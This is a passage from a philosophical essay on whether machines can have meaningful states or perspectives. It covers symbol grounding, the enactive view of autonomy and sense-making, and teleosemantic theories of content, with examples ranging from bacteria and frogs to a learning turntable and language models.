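A dictionary explains each word with other words, so someone who knew none of them could look words up forever without learning what any of them was about. Computer symbols seem to be in the same position if they are connected only to other symbols. This is the **symbol grounding problem**, for which Lerchner cites Harnad (1990). Sensors look like the obvious solution. In the robot reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the robot's causal relations to things ground the symbols that apply to them.

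Lerchner grants that sensors and motors solve the "referential aspect" of the problem by connecting internal symbols to a stream of physical data. But he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that the robot might therefore have experiences, and he calls this mistake the **transduction fallacy**. In a robot, he says, a sensor turns heat into a voltage, and a converter that people have calibrated turns the voltage into a whole number. The program works only on such numbers, and a motor turns the result back into force. A neural network that goes straight from sensor readings to motor commands is no exception, because its chip still handles strings of digits in a format that engineers chose. Lerchner compares the robot to a weather model with live instruments, which does not become an atmosphere by receiving data about one.

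Lerchner's concession matters more for aboutness than the comparison does, because he is arguing about consciousness, and a weather model doesn't have to be an atmosphere to be about one. Searle thinks the camera's symbols mean nothing to the man inside the robot, and is unlikely to grant even reference. The turntable somewhat supports Lerchner's concession. Its number changes with the lamp's position whether or not the owner labels the display, and would still do so if everyone forgot what the device was for, whereas a road sign's meaning depends on people's continued habits of reading it.

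Grounding connects a machine's symbols to the world without relying on people, but it doesn't show that the symbols can be wrong. The turntable's number is connected to the reflection of the headlights just as well as to the lamp, and the owner's wishes are still the only reason given for calling it a mistake when the turntable turns towards the reflection.

### The powers that brains have

Searle considers it a biological fact that brain processes produce intentionality. He infers that anything else with intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain, and he calls the inference trivial. Thirty years later, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he still referred to the brain's "biologically specific powers". Dennett, as Allen recounts, disputes Searle's starting point and argues that not even human intentionality is intrinsic.

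He doesn't say which powers these are. This omission only slightly weakens his argument about programs, since we can tell that a recipe leaves something out by tasting the result, even if we don't know what is missing. It is a more serious problem for the claim that a controller has nothing else that could give it understanding, because we can't check whether a device lacks a power that nobody has identified.

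Lerchner gives the example of a mechanical heart, which pumps blood as a real one does but doesn't release the hormones that a real one releases. If understanding is like pumping, a device made of other materials could have it by doing the same job, but if it is like releasing a particular hormone, doing the same job isn't enough. Lerchner also points out that a computer simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar. But a missile actually tracks an aircraft rather than simulating the tracking, so anyone who thinks that understanding consists in skill can accept his point about photosynthesis.

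Chrisley, whose argument Bishop and Nasuto report, objects that even if computation isn't enough for consciousness, it doesn't follow that machine consciousness is impossible. A McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, since the driver also needs skill and a good pit crew, but McLarens can still win. Computation might likewise be a necessary part of a larger combination that is enough for consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto reply that only the physical processes have any effect, and that calling them computation adds nothing, just as the name "McLaren" doesn't help win races. But the car does help, whatever we call it, and a robot's program is also a physical arrangement in its memory that affects what the robot does, so the same robot may drop the glass if we load a different program.

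Bishop and Nasuto go further than Searle, who does not say what power a robot would need in order to understand. For them, the missing power is metabolism, the activity by which a living body keeps itself in existence. They had earlier criticised what they call **tin-can robots**, whose materials, sensors and motors come from an engineer instead of from the robot's own activity. They argue that better sensors and more varied behaviour would not help such a robot, because nothing that happens matters to it. Its low battery matters only to its owner, whereas a mouse's hunger matters to the mouse without anyone having to interpret it.

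Bishop and Nasuto support the point with an experiment in which Nasuto took part. The team grew rat nerve cells on a grid of electrodes. The cells received signals from a small mobile robot's sensors and sent back commands that controlled it, yet Bishop and Nasuto report no evidence of independent agency or understanding. They conclude that living tissue isn't enough when an engineer has merely built it into a machine. If they are right, Searle's causal powers can't belong to nerve cells as such.

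The experiment is weaker evidence than they suggest. They also hold that a creature could behave exactly like a mouse and still understand nothing, so behaviour can't show whether a creature understands anything. In that case, the rat-cell robot's behaviour can't show that it lacks understanding, and their conclusion has to rest on the argument about metabolism.

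## The view that only a self-producing system has a perspective

Bishop and Nasuto claim that nothing that happens to a robot matters to it. Thompson's theory of what a system must be like for anything to matter to it is based on how the system keeps itself in existence. The theory doesn't depend on what the system is made of or whether it runs a program, so it applies as much to a thermostat's metal strip as to a computer.

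Thompson belongs to the **enactive approach**, a family of theories on which cognition consists in an agent's active engagement with its surroundings. He introduced the name with Francisco Varela and Eleanor Rosch in 1991. O'Regan and Noë also explain perception through activity. Thompson wants to add to their theory an account of who is doing the perceiving, which he thinks it lacks.

### Knowledge needs a knower

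O'Regan and Noë say that a perceiver has practical knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies. Thompson's argument starts from the word "knowledge":

1. Knowledge implies a knower, an agent or self that has the knowledge.
2. A system is an agent or self only if it is autonomous, which means that it produces and maintains itself.
3. A missile's guidance system doesn't produce or maintain itself.
4. So the guidance system is not a knower, and its knowledge seems "merely attributed to the system by the observer".

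O'Regan and Noë could accept the first step and say that the knower is the missile. (Hutto would object even sooner, because he denies that being tuned to something is a way of knowing it.) The argument therefore depends mainly on the second step.

Di Paolo and Thompson, in *The Enactive Approach*, offer a reason to accept this view. They point out that we usually decide by convention where one thing ends and another begins, as with rivers and galaxies, and they think the same is true of robots. The camera and the steering circuit surely belong to a missile's guidance system, but it is less clear whether the fins or a ground radar station that sends corrections do. An engineer will draw the line wherever it suits the job. If there is no fact about what the system is, it is hard to see how there could be a fact about what it knows. Di Paolo and Thompson think a living body is different because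 it constantly makes and maintains the difference between itself and its surroundings.

Being a single solid object can't be what makes something a knower, because a rock is one too. So we can't say that the knower is everything inside a missile's casing just because the missile is a single solid object. Self-production remains a candidate, but this doesn't show that it is the right one.

### Processes that keep one another going

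In everyday English, a vacuum cleaner is autonomous if it can clean a room without supervision. Thompson means something else by the word. An autonomous system in his sense defines itself, while a **heteronomous** system is one that something outside it defines and controls, as a bank's designers do with a cash machine. He takes his definition of **organisational autonomy** from Varela, who set two conditions:

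- The processes that make up the system depend on one another for their generation and for their realisation as a system.
- Together, they constitute the system as a unity in whatever domain they exist.

The standard example is a living cell. Its membrane keeps chemicals together so they can react, and the reactions produce the materials that repair the membrane. Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana called this self-production **autopoiesis**. Thompson and Stapleton (2008) say in *Making Sense of Sense-Making* that it is only one form of autonomy. They suggest that nervous systems, immune systems and social groups may also be autonomous, although none builds a membrane around itself.

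Di Paolo and Thompson describe testing whether a system is autonomous by interfering with one process at a time and watching the others. If another process stops, the first was enabling it, but if it only changes, the first has just a contextual effect on it. For example, turning a thermostat's dial changes the room's temperature, but unplugging the air conditioning stops temperature regulation. A group of processes has **operational closure** if each of them enables, and depends on, others in the group. The group may still need things from outside. A plant depends on sunlight, but the sun doesn't depend on the plant, so the sun is not part of the plant's network.

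We can try this on the turntable that follows a lamp. If we cut the camera's cable, the circuit has nothing to subtract and the motor stops, so the camera enables the subtraction and the subtraction enables the motor. If we disconnect the motor instead, the camera still takes pictures and the circuit still subtracts. The motor affects *which* picture the camera takes next, but it doesn't enable the camera to take one. The parts influence one another in a circle, as in any device with negative feedback, but the turntable lacks operational closure because no other part of it enables the camera.

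Di Paolo and Thompson add a condition, **precariousness**, because some trivial systems also have operational closure. A process is precarious if it would stop without the rest of the network, even with outside help. A cell's reactions are precarious, so the cell must stay active to remain a cell. The turntable's parts are not precarious, since they would last for years in storage.

### Food for a bacterium, a target for a missile

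Thompson's main example is a bacterium in water with more sugar in some places than in others. The bacterium tumbles until it happens to face a direction in which its exposure to sugar increases, and then it swims forward. Receptors in its membrane detect the sugar, and its rotating flagella propel it. What the bacterium senses and how it moves therefore depend on each other.

All of this is also true of the turntable, but the bacterium's steering helps to maintain the processes that make it a bacterium. A chemist could describe the sugar in the water without mentioning bacteria, but the sugar is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. Thompson concludes that the bacterium's own organisation gives the sugar a significance it would otherwise lack. He calls this having a perspective, and he does not claim that the bacterium thinks about sugar.

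A perspective of this kind is a relation between a system and its surroundings, so we couldn't find it by looking only inside the system. Thompson and Stapleton borrow a comparison from Di Paolo: we can't find out whether a baby is a twin by inspecting her, however closely. But whether she is a twin doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the same may be true of whether the sugar is food.

Being a target, like being food, is a relation to something else. For an aircraft to matter in this way to the missile itself, tracking it must help to keep the missile in existence, perhaps by supplying fuel or materials for repairs. But the missile destroys itself when it succeeds, and would last much longer if it missed every aircraft and landed intact. The aircraft is a target because of what the air force wants.

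Behaviour may count as an individual's own even if it doesn't prolong that individual's life. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a human intruder, but that doesn't show that the intruder meant nothing to the bee. An enactive theorist could say that the sting helps maintain the colony, which Thompson and Stapleton consider a possible autonomous system. But then the colony's upkeep would explain why the intruder matters, and we would still have to explain why the intruder matters to the bee.

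How some bacteria steer seems to depend on whether they are actually feeding. Di Paolo and Thompson report that, in some species, a chemical that resembles a nutrient but can't nourish the cell doesn't attract it, even though the chemical excites its sensors. Researchers had assumed for decades that bacteria swim towards nourishment in the same way whether they are hungry or full, but Di Paolo and Thompson say that this assumption often fails. If it were true, the steering would work independently of the metabolism it serves, and the bacterium would look more like the turntable.

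Chemicals like these also provide a case of error. A bacterium that relies on its sensors alone may swim towards one of them, much as the turntable turns towards a reflection. The turntable's turn is a mistake only because its owner wanted it to follow the lamp, but the bacterium will starve if it stays near the chemical, whatever anyone wants. The bacterium therefore seems to pass a test that the turntable fails, as long as starving counts as a failure and not just as something that happens to bacteria.

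### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. A bread knife serves the purpose of cutting bread, but only the person holding it has that purpose. By this distinction, the torpedo that Rosenblueth and colleagues called "intrinsically purposeful" merely serves a navy's purpose, however well its feedback works. Netland (2022) recounts in *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of perception* that Jonas's work encouraged enactive theorists to attribute purposes to even the simplest organisms.

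Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, reconstruct the reasoning behind this view. We are living things, and we know from our own experience what it is like to have goals and to care how things turn out. Other organisms are alive too, so we have no reason to assume that they lack what we find in ourselves. This is a weak argument about bacteria, because we also have brains, and we can't tell from our own case whether our goals come from being alive or from having brains.

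Kant suggested a way to connect purpose with how a thing is put together, without relying on our experience of our own lives. The wheels of a watch move one another, but a watchmaker has to make them, and what they are for depends on the watchmaker's plans. The parts of an organism produce and maintain one another, so we can say what each part is for without mentioning anyone's plans. Di Paolo and Thompson call this "intrinsic teleology or immanent purposiveness", and say Kant held that living things appear to have it because they organise themselves.

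Kant thought we had to judge organisms as though they had purposes, but he did not claim that they do. In *Life after Kant* (2002), Andreas Weber and Varela argued that autopoiesis makes these purposes real. On their view, a cell's organisation already involves the aim of maintaining that organisation, without an observer having to add it.

### Better and worse

Even if they are right, self-production alone is a very crude standard. A bacterium with enough energy for ten hours and one with enough for ten minutes are both alive, so by this standard they are doing equally well. In Netland's example of a system sliding towards a cliff, nothing would be bad for the system until it was destroyed. The standard can't explain why the bacterium should swim towards more sugar when it already has enough to survive for the moment.

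Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added a second requirement, **adaptivity**. Netland quotes his definition, under which an adaptive system can, in some circumstances, distinguish changes that bring it closer to the limits of what it can survive from changes that take it further away. It can also slow down or reverse the dangerous changes before it reaches those limits. A bacterium that responds to a falling supply of sugar by searching for more would be doing this.

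Adaptivity allows for degrees in how well a system is doing. Thompson and Stapleton mention health, sickness, stress and fatigue, which make no sense if a system can only survive or die. They conclude that cognition requires both self-maintenance and adaptivity, a combination they call **adaptive autonomy**. Behaviour that responds to things as better or worse for the system itself is **sense-making**, and on this theory it is the basis of everything we call understanding. Sense-making does not require representations, so a bacterium needs no inner map of sugar and only has to treat it as worth approaching.

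Adaptivity resembles the negative feedback in a thermostat, since both involve registering which way something is changing and acting against the change. But the thermostat's owner decides what counts as too cold, whereas the limit that matters to a cell is the point at which its processes would stop supporting one another, which nobody chose.

On the enactive view, a limit that nobody chose is not enough to give a system a perspective. Suppose a thermostat has a switch that turns it off before it overheats. Physics sets the temperature at which its parts would melt, and the switch responds to the danger in time, so the thermostat is adaptive. But the enactive theorist can reply that it isn't precarious, because it doesn't have to do anything to go on existing and would usually be safest switched off. Adaptivity therefore matters only in combination with precariousness. Enactive theorists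 and Maturana disagree about whether even the two together produce a purpose.

### Circles and candle flames

Maturana helped invent the theory of autopoiesis, but he denied that autopoiesis gives living things purposes. Villalobos and Ward, who defend him against Thompson, describe his attitude to life as strictly naturalistic, meaning that we should study organisms as we study rivers or lightning, which have no goals and for which nothing is good or bad.

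Maturana first disagrees about self-determination. He holds that outside events can trigger a change in a system, but that the system's own structure determines what the change will be. Pressing a button makes a tape recorder play music but has a quite different effect on a washing machine, because the two are built differently. Structure determines how every physical system changes, so self-determination in this sense can't distinguish organisms from cash machines. Thompson could answer that "controlled from the outside" refers to control by the machine's designer, not by the person who presses the button. He could also distinguish organisms by their operational closure, which most machines lack.

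Villalobos and Ward argue that closure doesn't help Thompson. An animal's movements affect what it senses, and what it senses affects how it moves. Thompson accepts that such a process has no first step except the one an observer chooses. Villalobos and Ward compare it to a circle, which has no beginning or end and doesn't point anywhere. The surroundings are just one part of the circle, so nothing in the circle shows that the rest is directed at them. Maturana even says that a living system, in its own operation, has no inside or outside.

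This seems right about the circle of sensing and moving. The turntable has such a circle too, so if that circle were enough for a perspective, the turntable would have one. But the circle Di Paolo and Thompson describe consists of enabling relations, and it has a boundary that nobody has to choose. The cell's membrane and reactions belong to the network because they support it and depend on it. The sugar supports the network without depending on it, so it lies outside, as the sun does for the plant.

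Villalobos and Ward raise a harder case for Thompson, a candle flame. Thompson emphasises that a bacterium interacts with some features of its surroundings and not others. So does a flame, which needs oxygen but doesn't react with argon. Hot water also draws flavour out of tea leaves but leaves the bag intact. Nobody thinks that the flame values oxygen or that the water is looking for tea. Villalobos and Ward ask why a closed circle and selective interaction should together be enough for a perspective if neither is enough alone.

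The flame may be an even better example than they realise, because it seems to have operational closure and precariousness too. Its heat turns wax into vapour, and the burning vapour produces the heat. If either process stops, so does the other. A candle flame therefore looks like an autonomous system by Di Paolo and Thompson's test, but few people would credit it with a perspective for that reason.

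Adaptivity might exclude the flame. When oxygen runs short, the flame shrinks and goes out, and nothing in it registers the shortage and acts to find more, whereas the bacterium does something like that when its sugar runs low. Villalobos and Ward deliberately leave adaptivity aside, so they haven't shown that this answer fails. But the answer makes the view depend on adaptivity much more than Thompson's original argument suggests, because self-production supplies a limit that nobody chose, while adaptivity enables a system to steer by it.

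Maturana could still describe all of this without calling anything good or bad. When sugar runs low, the bacterium's chemistry changes, and its movements change as a result. We know which outcomes keep it alive, but calling its survival a success is a further claim. Enactive theorists think that a system that has to act to exist thereby has an interest in existing. Their opponents see only a system that exists for as long as it acts in certain ways. I don't think the facts about the bacterium's organisation can settle this disagreement.

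Even if Maturana is right, it doesn't follow that the missile has a perspective or that it lacks one. People have goals and perspectives, and if these don't come from self-production, they must come from something else, which a machine might also have. To exclude the missile, Thompson needs self-maintenance to be *necessary* for a perspective, but Maturana's argument and the candle flame example show at most that it isn't sufficient.

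### Explaining how perception develops

Degenaar and O'Regan dispute the claim that self-production is necessary. They discuss conscious perception, but much of what they say would apply equally to practical understanding. They accept that being alive may help to explain how people come to perceive as they do. Our muscles could contract in a vast number of combinations, but we use only some of them, partly because we have to save energy and survive. These habits determine which sensorimotor contingencies we can learn. If we never moved our eyes, for example, we would presumably never learn how the image shifts when they move. Degenaar and O'Regan compare all of this to the scaffolding used to build a stone bridge, and hold that it is no part of perceiving itself.

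Degenaar and O'Regan support this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's story of a "swampman", a creature that comes into existence by accident but is exactly like a living person. They think its experiences would be no less vivid than ours, even though it has had no time to develop its way of dealing with the world. This is a problem for any theory that makes perception depend on the perceiver's past. But Thompson defines autonomy by how a system's processes support one another now. The swampman's cells would be repairing their membranes from the first moment, so Thompson can accept that it perceives.

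Another of their examples is an organism that a drug has left unable to develop new ways of perceiving and acting, but that still responds to its surroundings. They doubt we should say it has no experience. Again, this doesn't obviously conflict with Di Paolo's theory. An animal that has stopped learning can still look for water when it is thirsty, and that may be all the adaptivity he requires.

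They argue more effectively that Thompson hasn't shown why an agent must be autonomous in his strong sense. They describe a weaker sense, in which a system is autonomous if its behaviour follows a pattern that depends on the system itself and that its present surroundings don't fully determine. A robot that returns to an unfinished job after an interruption might be autonomous in this sense, but the turntable isn't, because its next turn depends only on the picture in front of it. If weak autonomy is enough for there to be a knower, Thompson's first step is true but his second is false.

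### Netland's reply

Netland defends the enactive approach against Degenaar and O'Regan, who take it to claim that metabolism is part of perception. He first replies that it requires only adaptive autonomy, which can exist at levels other than the cell. Smoking a cigarette, for instance, does nothing for the smoker's survival, but he still has to put the cigarette between his lips, find the lighter and light it, in the right order and the right way. According to the enactive theorists whom Netland follows, a person's habits form a network that maintains itself, so an action can go well or badly for the smoker *as a smoker* while it harms him as an organism.

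This makes the theory more plausible as an account of people, who do many things that don't help them survive. It also makes the theory less clear. We can say exactly when a cell has fallen apart, but it is much harder to say when a network of habits has, or how we would find out.

Netland then argues that we can't separate a perceiver's abilities from how it maintains itself. A missile and an animal may track moving things in similar ways, but the animal's tracking helps to sustain the animal, whereas designers fixed the missile's identity in advance. He admits that this argument assumes the enactive account of perception and doesn't yet support it. He supports the account by describing how things matter to us when we perceive them. A footballer sees the ball as a chance to score. A cup of coffee may look inviting, or it may be in the way when we want to put down some papers.

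Degenaar and O'Regan try to explain this by our tendencies to act. They suggest that if I'm inclined to comfort a friend when she is sad, this inclination may be part of what it is like to see her sadness. Netland objects that this reverses the order of explanation, since I want to comfort her because of what I see, and that a list of my tendencies would leave out how her sadness moves me.

He seems right that the list would leave something out, and it is hard to believe that a swerving aircraft affects a missile in this way. But that doesn't settle whether only an adaptive autonomous system can be affected in this way. Netland argues that it can because caring and self-regulation have a similar structure. A perceiver cares about what might happen to her, and an adaptive system regulates itself with respect to what might happen to it. This similarity is a reason to look for a connection,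 but it doesn't show that caring depends on self-maintenance.

Netland agrees with Degenaar and O'Regan that we should be able to see in behaviour whether something perceives. He thinks that we see more than skill, since other people's behaviour shows us that things matter to them. He says that merely imitating perceptual behaviour is not enough for an artificial system to count as perceiving, because the system would be acting as it was designed to act and its own existence would not be at stake. But if it kept up the full pattern of a perceiver's behaviour for long enough, he says, we would need very good reasons to deny that it perceives. He adds that such a system would also meet the behavioural criteria for adaptive autonomy, so it would not count against the enactive approach.

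This is hard to reconcile with Di Paolo and Thompson's test, where the result depends on which processes stop when we interfere with others. Degenaar and O'Regan's imaginary robot with human abilities might satisfy Netland's behavioural criteria for years. Yet if we took out its batteries, its parts would stay intact without one another. Netland could say that behaviour is only evidence of autonomy, and that we might open the robot and find it isn't autonomous. But then the robot's outward behaviour wouldn't settle whether it perceives, and Degenaar and O'Regan could repeat their complaint that the enactive approach makes perception depend on something other than what perceivers can do.

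## The view that a history of selection or learning gives content

**Teleosemantics**, the theory behind the example of the toad's nerve cell, holds that a state's content depends on the function the state acquired through selection or learning. Thompson's theory, by contrast, concerns how a system's processes support one another now. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) credits teleosemantics to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, with later work by David Papineau and Karen Neander. It adds that a state represents something only if the mechanism that produces the state has the right history and something in the organism uses the state to guide behaviour, so merely varying with the thing isn't enough.

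### Whose reason is it?

Fred Dretske, another philosopher, developed his own version in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He wanted to know how a body's behavior can be explained partly by what its states indicate. In a thermostat, the bend of the metal strip (C) indicates that the room is cold (F) and causes the heating to come on (M). The heating comes on at a particular moment because the strip bends and closes a contact. But the bend switches on the heating rather than the doorbell because an engineer connected the strip to the heating, and did so because the bend indicates the temperature. The fact that C indicates F therefore helps to explain why C causes M, but only because that fact was the engineer's reason for making the connection.

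An animal that learns can do its own wiring. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Dretske's idea with a bird that pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. After enough rewarding pecks, that state comes to cause pecking. Nobody made this connection on purpose, and it would not have formed if the state had gone with gravel instead. Dretske's account has three conditions:

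1. An internal state C goes with a condition F.
2. The system learns to do M when it is in C.
3. It learns this partly because C goes with F.

When all three hold, C has the function of indicating F and therefore represents it. Dretske is even willing to say that the bird believes a red pellet is in front of it.

Dennett objected that evolution or design could set up the same connection, so it isn't clear why Dretske insists on learning. The simplest reply is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer, would also qualify. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying because its only basis is that the result would be unwelcome. He suggests that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew, but admits that this requirement needs a fuller defence.

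### What a signal's users need

Millikan explains what a state means by starting with whatever uses it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this approach with monkey calls. One monkey produces a call, and the behaviour of the monkeys that respond to it, its "consumers", determines what it means. If they respond by climbing trees, and climbing has saved monkeys from leopards, then the call means that a leopard is near, because climbing serves its purpose only when one is. Within a single animal, the producer might be the eye and the consumer might be whatever controls the tongue.

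The two versions can differ on unreliable signals. If nine calls in ten are false alarms, the habit of climbing could still have spread, because an unnecessary climb does little harm and a leopard may kill. On Millikan's approach, the call can still mean that a leopard is near, since the one correct call in ten explains why monkeys respond at all. Dretske would find this harder to say, because he starts from a state that already correlates with what it represents.

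### A bacterium that swims the wrong way

Both versions offer a standard of error that doesn't come from people's purposes. In an example Dretske made famous, some bacteria contain tiny magnets that turn them like compass needles. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards to the north, so bacteria there that swim towards magnetic north also swim down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which poisons them. If we move one to the southern hemisphere, where the field slopes upwards to the north, its magnets lead it up into the oxygen.

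Although nothing in the bacterium has broken and nobody had any plans for it, it seems to have made a mistake, since it has these magnets only because they led its ancestors to safe water. An enactive theorist could also call this a mistake, because the oxygen threatens the bacterium now. According to teleosemantics, it would be a mistake even if a current immediately carried the bacterium back down.

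By Dretske's three conditions, the bacterium still doesn't swim for a reason of its own, because it learned nothing. Whether its magnets failed depends on how we describe their function. If their function is only to line the bacterium up with the magnetic field, they worked properly in both hemispheres.

### A turntable that learns

We can build a turntable that satisfies Dretske's conditions. It has the same camera, but its motor accepts two commands, A and B, and the circuit starts by choosing between them at random. After each turn, a program gives a score of 1 if the lamp is nearer the middle of the picture than before, and 0 if it isn't. The circuit estimates the score for each command when the lamp is on the right and when it is on the left. Every estimate starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new score.

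Suppose A turns the table to the right. With the lamp on the right, the estimate for A rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875 over three tries, while the estimate for B stays at 0, and the circuit comes to select A. If someone had reversed the motor's wiring before training, B would have received the points and the circuit would have come to select B, so the engineer doesn't need to know which way the motor is wired.

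The circuit has a state that tends to occur when the lamp is on the right, and because of that correlation it learns to give a certain command in that state. Unlike the thermostat, the trained turntable seems to owe the connection between state and command to its own history. But an engineer wrote the **reward function**, the rule that awards the points. If the rule had awarded points for turning away from the lamp, the turntable would have learned to turn away, as the astronomer wanted.

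A defender of Dretske can point out that the bird didn't choose what tastes good either. Evolution had largely settled that before the bird hatched, and we don't conclude that the bird's learning belongs to someone else. A critic can answer that evolution, unlike the engineer, has no purposes. This difference is real, but it concerns where the standard came from rather than whether it still depends on anyone. Even if everyone forgot the turntable, its circuit would still choose A because A brought the lamp nearer. The trained turntable therefore comes closer than the original one to having a standard that doesn't depend on people's purposes.

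### Functions and goals

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to satisfy. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, the network assigns a probability to every category, and the training algorithm then adjusts its connections to make the correct label more likely next time. Through training, a certain pattern of activity comes to occur when the network is shown a panda, and it comes to cause the answer "panda" because it occurs with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore satisfies the conditions, but Butlin denies that it pursues any goal. He compares it with a heart, which has a function and can fail to perform it but isn't an agent.

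AlexNet was trained by **supervised learning**, in which the system receives the right answer to each input, and its own answers don't affect which input comes next. In **reinforcement learning**, the system receives only a score, and its actions affect what it encounters next. An action that scores nothing can therefore still be worth taking if it leads to a situation in which the system can score more.

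Butlin explains how a system can learn this by a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this difference:

R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

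For example, a household robot holding a tray might earn 1 point for picking up a glass, which requires free hands, 0.5 points for ringing a bell, which ends the task, and nothing for putting down the tray. If γ is 0.9 and, for simplicity, the robot corrects the whole difference at once, its estimate for putting down the tray stays at 0 the first time it does so. It then happens to pick up the glass, and the estimate for that becomes 1. The next time it puts down the tray, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0, so the estimate for putting down the tray becomes 0.9. This is more than the 0.5 points for ringing the bell, so the robot now prefers to put down the tray, even though that action has never earned it anything directly.

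Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs, through a process that is sensitive to what its actions lead to. Functions belong to parts of a system, he says, while goals belong to whole systems that have learned in this way. By this standard, the turntable has parts with functions but probably no goal, because it learned from one score at a time and ignored what each turn would lead to. The robot has a goal. If holding the glass helped it earn reward during training, dropping the glass is a failure for the robot and not only for its user. (Butlin doesn't mean that the robot has the glass in mind, only that this standard applies to it.)

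Butlin's view also makes agency depend on a system's past. Engineers could record the robot's choices and use supervised learning to train a second robot to copy them. Both robots would put down the tray in the same circumstances, but Butlin would call only the original an agent. The original would remain an agent even if the engineers switched off its learning, because its earlier learning would still explain what it does.

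### Does a trained network refer to anything?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply teleosemantics to neural networks that learn from text. They ask how the lists of numbers inside such a network could be about dogs or rainstorms, which is Harnad's symbol grounding problem in a new form. In a later blog post, they set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and the system must have the state because carrying that information helped it persist or reproduce.

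Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can meet both conditions. People write about the world they live in, so text carries information about that world, much as books give readers information about quarks. Companies then train their chatbots further to give accurate answers, and this training preserves internal states that help produce those answers. An answer's accuracy depends on the world, not just on other text. They don't claim that the models understand anything.

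Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding. A language model attached to a robot doesn't gain new reference just because the robot moves. Searle's critics wanted to add a camera and motors to his Chinese room, but Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask whether the system had acquired its states because they guided successful behaviour. They think some states in recent robot controllers qualify, because training links what the robot senses to which of its movements succeed.

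In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also choose the settings of an ordinary industrial controller because those settings guide successful behaviour. In both cases, he says, a person judges the success. For example, the engineer of the first turntable might try a k of 2.5, then 1.5, then 0.5, and keep the last because the camera settles quickly on the lamp.

One difference is that the engineer's trials only determine how far the table turns for a given offset. The engineer had already connected the offset to the motor, knowing what the offset indicated, whereas a network can form such connections during training. But engineers could also train a controller by hand, connecting wires at random and keeping whichever arrangement worked. A defender of teleosemantics should probably accept that such a controller has content, and that having content is a modest achievement.

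*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that a machine's content depends on what people design or use it for, not on how it was trained. A chatbot that learned to predict words has the function of answering questions if people use it for that. Its parts get their functions by contributing to this use, even if nobody knows what they do. The paper compares them to minerals in ancient Roman concrete, which form tiny plates that make the concrete durable in seawater, though the Romans knew nothing about this.

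Suppose a theatre buys the trained turntable to follow an actor in a white suit, and it turns towards a lamp in the wings. This is a success by the standard of its training but a mistake by the theatre's. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* favours the theatre's standard, because researchers who look inside networks usually want to know how well the networks will do their current jobs. That is a good reason for those researchers to attend to current use, but it doesn't show that training gives a machine no content, since the same state could have one content from its history and another from its users.

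### Flies, food or small dark things?

Frogs snap at flies, but they also snap at small dark pellets that someone flicks past them. Maturana was a co-author of *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), and philosophers have used frogs to test theories of content ever since. Whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake depends on what the state in its brain means:

| What passes the frog | If it means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark thing" |
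|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A poisonous fly | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |
| A pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |

In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark things that moved past were flies, and nearly all the flies were food. Selection would therefore have favoured the same frogs whether we take the meaning to be "small dark thing", "fly" or "food". *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* uses "fly" when explaining the theory. "Food" fits Millikan's approach better, because snapping helped frogs only when it fed them. Dretske's account suggests starting from what the eye can detect, which makes "small dark thing" a better fit, but then the frog that snaps at the pellet makes no error.

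This is a form of what *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls Fodor's disjunction problem, after the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If both flies and pellets cause a state, we need a reason to say that it means "fly" and is sometimes wrong, rather than that it means "fly or pellet" and is always right.

Perhaps no English word is suitable. Allen discusses the similar objection that we can't say what a dog believes about a squirrel, because our word "squirrel" has associations that the dog knows nothing about. He replies that we could find out which differences the dog responds to and then describe its belief at greater length. This would also help with the frog, but experiments on what it can tell apart wouldn't settle whether snapping at a pellet is a mistake.

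The trained turntable has the same difficulty, since the lamp was the only light in the room during training, but we can examine its scoring program. If the program awarded points for bringing the brightest column to the middle, turning towards a reflection would have earned them too, and nothing in the training favours the lamp. If it located the lamp with a separate sensor, turning towards a reflection would have earned nothing unless it also happened to bring the lamp nearer. On Millikan's approach, the turntable's state would then be about the lamp, and turning towards the headlights' reflection would be a mistake. A trained machine's content may therefore be more definite than a frog's, though only because an engineer wrote a definite rule.

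### Swampman and the factory robot

Thompson can grant more to Davidson's swampman, the accidental duplicate of a living person, than teleosemantics can. According to teleosemantics, the swampman's states have no history and so are not about anything, even when he greets his double's friends by name. Butlin accepts a similar result for agency, saying that it is correct to deny that a swampman would immediately be an agent.

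The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a less demanding account of the history that content requires. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), he allows that a disposition can become stable through natural selection, through helping an individual persist, or through learning from feedback. On this account, a swampman who burned his hand and learned to avoid stoves might soon have a state that represented them, though he would have no such state in his first minute.

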